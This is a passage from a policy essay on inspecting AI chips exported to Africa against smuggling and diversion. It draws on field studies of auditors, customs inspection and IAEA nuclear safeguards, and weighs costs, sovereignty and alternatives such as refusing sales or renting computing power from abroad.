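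The private auditors' reports mattered in Gujarat because they gave accurate information to a regulator that already had the power to punish plants. The researchers matched 8,627 government inspections of these plants to 4,269 official responses, which ranged from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity.

### Roads in Indonesia

Honest inspectors can still miss a lot of theft. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Javanese villages that were each about to surface a dirt road, typically with around $8,800 of public money. After construction, engineers dug into the roads to measure the materials, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. On average, about 24% of the money that villages said they had spent was missing.

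This happened even though the programme, financed by a World Bank loan, paid out in three instalments and required a village meeting to approve the accounts before the second and third. An exporter who sends chips in batches could make the same mistake, because withholding the next batch of 2,000 chips works only if someone has reliably checked the one before.

Before work began, Olken told a random group of villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, up from the usual 4% chance. Missing spending fell by eight percentage points, but almost 20% of spending still disappeared in the audited villages. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which rarely amounted to proof of a crime. Officials in those villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, perhaps because the auditors were less likely to object to that. A chip owner who faces regular counts could similarly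 keep all the servers in place and rent them to a banned customer.

Olken also tried to get villagers to watch the officials by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings in each village. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing didn't measurably fall. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) re-examined the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that the invitations did reduce losses in villages that expected no audit. The effect vanished where an audit was due, possibly because villagers left the monitoring to the auditors. Data-centre staff might likewise leave it to inspectors, so an inspection scheme should keep inviting and rewarding tips. A tip from an informant exposed the Cape Town businessman who shipped nuclear triggers to Pakistan.

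### Customs inspectors in the Philippines

From the mid-1980s, many developing countries hired European companies to inspect imports before they left the exporting country. The inspectors recorded each shipment's contents and value, and often sealed the container. Customs officers at home still collected the duty, but their superiors could check the amount against the inspectors' report.

*Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) examined what happened when the Philippines tightened its inspection scheme. At first, shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so smugglers split or undervalued their cargo. In 1990 the government lowered the limit to $2,500 and then to $500. The inspections covered goods from only nine Asian countries, so Yang could compare them with goods from everywhere else.

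Importers used the old method of avoiding duty less, but they sent more goods through export processing zones, where no duty was payable. The shift equalled 2.7% of all imports from the nine countries, and Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. The government gained $24.6 million, mostly in extra duty, but spent $28 million on additional inspections and lost $33.3 million in duty through the zones, for a net loss of $36.8 million.

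The shift was larger for goods with high duties and large trade volumes. Using a zone was probably expensive to set up but cheap for each further shipment, so it suited big smugglers. Chip smugglers have a similar choice. Putting a false label on a crate needs little preparation, while setting up a cloud company takes money and time but lets them order chips by the thousand. Inspections that catch only mislabelled crates could push the best-funded smugglers towards setting up cloud companies.

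Hired inspectors did much better elsewhere. *Integrity for Hire* (Yang, 2008) found that in countries that used them between 1980 and 2000, import duty revenue rose by 15–30% in the first five years, and a typical scheme brought in 2.6 times what it cost. Yang attributes the difference to coverage, since the Philippine scheme applied to less than half of imports at the time. *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, by Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, concludes that inspections reduced fraud in the Philippines, though in its theoretical model they could either reduce or increase it. This suggests that partial coverage would be risky for chips. If inspectors visited only countries where buyers need a licence, smugglers would have a good reason to order through Morocco or Kenya.

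### An inspection scheme for chips

BIS could accredit private auditors to inspect chips abroad, as Avellar notes, but it has no system for doing so. The Gujarat experiment suggests a design in which chip sellers would pay into a common fund and an independent body would choose each site's auditor by lottery. A different firm would repeat a fifth of the inspections.

With 200 sites holding 100,000 chips, and Avellar's price of $5,000 a visit, the annual cost would be:

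- Four visits to each site: 800 × $5,000 = $4 million
- Repeat visits: 160 × $5,000 = $800,000

At Cassava's planned spending of $60,000 a chip, the chips would be worth $6 billion, so the scheme would cost 0.08% of their value each year. The customs inspectors charged about 1% of each shipment's value. If an auditor filed ten false reports, there would be an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that a second team would check at least one.

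Africa would need only a small team of inspectors. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that the continent has roughly 15,000 GPUs, which would fill fewer than 1,900 servers. Two people who together checked 250 servers a day could count them all in eight working days, plus travel and the time to read each GPU's electronic identity.

The analogy with Gujarat has limits because servers can be moved in an afternoon. A factory that polluted on Monday will probably still be polluting ten days later, so a second reading is a fair test of the first. But if a second team found an empty rack after ten days, nobody could tell whether the first auditor had lied or the owner had removed the servers after the audit. The second visit would have to come within a day or so, or the first auditor would need to leave proof that the chips were there.

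Chips can provide that proof better than a smokestack can. The auditor can send each GPU the same challenge that a landmark server sends, and forward the signed reply directly to the registry. A bribed auditor couldn't forge the reply, but he could still ignore signs that someone had brought the servers in just for the day.

The bribes could also be much larger than a Gujarati factory would pay. An importer offered a young Philippine customs agent 5 million pesos, about ten years' salary, to let one shipment through, and she refused (Peña-Reyes and Gloria, 2014). No inspection fee can match an offer of that size, so the scheme shouldn't depend on one person's honesty.

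Inspections would have to cover goods leaving through official ports as well as the data centre itself. Kim and Tajima (2023), in *Smuggling and Border Enforcement*, argue that fences and patrols merely divert smuggling to official crossings when officials there collude. South African copper already leaves the country in ordinary containers with false papers.

Inspection companies need supervision as well. Swiss investigators alleged that two of the largest, SGS and Cotecna, paid kickbacks in the 1990s to win a customs contract in Pakistan. A separate company should therefore make the repeat visits, and chip owners should not choose the companies that count their chips.

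### How nuclear inspectors do it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree to let it check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each government reports how much material it has and where. Inspectors compare those reports with the site operators' records, take measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering.

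The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its checks around the amount of material someone would need for a bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. It aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the plutonium is nearly ready for use in a weapon. A chip inspectorate could, for example, aim to detect the loss of 28 servers of B300 chips within a month, since that many would reach the threshold in the American rule on remote access.

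Chips are easier to count than plutonium, some of which sits in pipes and tanks where every measurement has an error. How much of the system could work without a treaty depends on what each part requires from the host government:

| IAEA method | Version for chips | What the host government must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | A register of every chip, its owner and its address | Companies to report to a foreign body |
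| Seals | Numbered seals on crates and stored spares | Very little |
| Cameras | Cameras on loading docks and server-hall doors | Footage to leave the country |
| Routine visits | Visits under the sales contract | Visas and entry |
| Searches for undeclared sites | Searches of warehouses and unknown data centres | A search by its own police, or special powers for inspectors |

A seller can put most of the first four into a contract, but the last depends on the state. The IAEA once had serious trouble when the last was missing. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. The agency later obtained wider rights of access in countries that agreed to them, but it still depends on consent. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, and Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras in 2022.

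The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections, and it lets the IAEA report a government that cheats to the UN Security Council. No treaty covers AI chips, so if Kenya turned an inspector away, the inspector could only tell the seller to stop deliveries. That would deter only a company that still wants more chips.

Even good safeguards leave the host country responsible for preventing theft. The IAEA's seals and ledgers, for example, cannot keep intruders out. In November 2007, armed men got through an electric fence at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, where South Africa keeps highly enriched uranium from its dismantled weapons programme. They shot an employee in the control room and escaped, though they did not reach the uranium.

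### Whose infrastructure is it?

Host countries may reasonably object to foreigners controlling machines that their hospitals, banks and ministries depend on. In May 2026, Yinka Adegoke, Africa editor of the news site Semafor, compared digital infrastructure to a road that foreigners may build, but "you shouldn’t let them decide where it goes". Hardy Pemhiwa, Cassava's chief executive, told Semafor that countries should be clear in law about what they can never hand over. That would be a good basis for an inspection agreement, which could let auditors read the identity of each chip but forbid them to copy customers' data or change how a machine works.

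The inspectors need not be American. Since 1991, Brazil and Argentina have run a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to check the other's nuclear sites, alongside the IAEA. South African and Kenyan auditors could inspect each other's data centres in the same way. Local lenders, such as a Johannesburg pension fund, could also insist on counting the chips they hold as collateral without threatening sovereignty. According to Semafor, African pension funds and other institutional investors manage more than $2 trillion, and Pemhiwa considers finance the industry's biggest bottleneck.

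Most African governments have little to bargain with. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) finds that AI infrastructure there relies mostly on foreign investment by large technology companies, and that few governments spend much on AI themselves. Reliance on a single chip maker adds to the problem, as Whitehead (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia Investigation Highlights How Much Africa’s AI Build-Out Depends on One Supplier* when the board's inquiry shook Nvidia in November.

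Monitoring chips also raises surveillance concerns, because a record of when each chip is busy could reveal that a bank is building a new system or that a ministry has started a project. Location checks don't reveal this, so a body independent of the seller could rely on them and ask for workload data only if the chip count didn't match. But the biggest gap is remote access by banned customers, and catching it requires looking at customer records, which is more intrusive than the other controls.

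Fear of a remote shut-off has some basis. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by a Russian company, after the European Union imposed sanctions that India had not adopted. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court. A country that runs its tax system on American hardware could expect similar treatment in a dispute with the United States.

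A shut-off can also help against theft. After looters emptied a Samsung warehouse in KwaZulu-Natal in July 2021, the company blocked the stolen televisions when they connected to the internet. A version for servers might be acceptable if using it required the consent of both the owner and a local court. But it would not stop an owner from diverting his own chips, and attackers might find a way to trigger it. It seems better to leave out the shut-off and rely on counting the chips.

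### What honest buyers would pay

Inspection fees are small, but delays can be expensive. If an auditor took a week longer than planned to approve a fully booked site with 2,000 H100s, the owner would lose more than $4.5 million in rent at African prices, almost as much as the whole 200-site scheme would cost in a year. A workable scheme therefore needs a deadline, after which the owner can switch on the machines and the inspector must finish the inspection while they run.

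Inspection fees would burden small buyers most. A university with one $480,000 server would find it hard to justify $20,000 a year for four visits. It could instead have one visit on delivery and remote checks after that. But the rule would have to count linked buyers as one, or smugglers would order one server through each of dozens of companies, as Philippine importers split their cargo to stay below the $5,000 limit.

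Buyers who find American conditions too burdensome may look to China. Okolo (2026), in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*, reports that Huawei has pledged more than $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories, and that Alibaba's cloud business operates in South Africa. Chinese companies are also funding ten times as much new power capacity on the continent as American ones. Okolo warns that African countries could become pawns in the contest and recommends that they spread their contracts across several regions instead of choosing a side.

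South-East Asian governments have tried to keep both American and Chinese options open. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, complained to the region's foreign ministers in July 2025 that export restrictions had become tools of geopolitical rivalry. In May that year, his deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, had announced that Malaysia would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. The episode suggests that governments consider Chinese hardware but still take American displeasure into account.

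Huawei's shortage of chips makes it harder for host countries to threaten to switch to Chinese suppliers, so inspections are easier to negotiate now than they will be once those suppliers have chips to spare. An agreement would be more likely to last if it also gave the host country something, such as faster deliveries for sites with a clean record.

### Refusing to sell, or renting from abroad

The United States could avoid the inspection problem by refusing to send advanced chips to places where it can't check on them. Africa has so few of these chips that a refusal there would barely reduce Nvidia's revenue, and it would prevent theft and diversion from sites that would otherwise have opened. But diversion would continue elsewhere, because the known routes run mostly through Asia and the United States.

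African researchers would bear much of the burden. Okolo cites a United Nations analysis that found only about 5% of the continent's AI researchers had the computing power they needed. Around 1% had GPUs on their own premises, and 4% could pay for limited cloud access. The rest relied on shared or free tools.

A refusal would also be hard to defend given American chip sales to China. *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026) reports a House committee's finding that Nvidia had sold, with the Commerce Department's approval, at least 879,000 AI chips to companies linked to China's military. That is almost 60 times Africa's entire stock. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that chip controls alone can't hold back Chinese AI, since developers there have found ways to do more with less hardware. It recommends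 several layers of control, including checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud.

Renting out chips that stay in a safer country is a more generous alternative, and it would also be cheaper. A Nairobi laboratory that used eight H100s continuously for 30 days would pay about $42,000 at the average world price of May 2026 and $78,000 at the African one. Models can be trained on distant machines. A chatbot's users would barely notice the extra seventh of a second a message takes to travel from Cape Town to London and back, although a system that has to react instantly might need local hardware.

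Remote provision removes the chance of local theft, but not the need to check who owns each customer. It also makes the sovereignty problem worse. The provider can end the service in a minute without having to collect any servers, and some public records may not legally leave the country. A cut undersea cable would interrupt all the remote services at once.

Many users could rent computing power abroad for occasional large training jobs and keep a modest local site for sensitive data and daily services. That would meet much of the demand with hundreds of easily counted chips in each country instead of tens of thousands. It would not satisfy a government that wants to build its own large models or attract a 500-megawatt investment. Morocco has already opted for a large site near Casablanca, where the seller could still write inspection rights into the contract before the first delivery.
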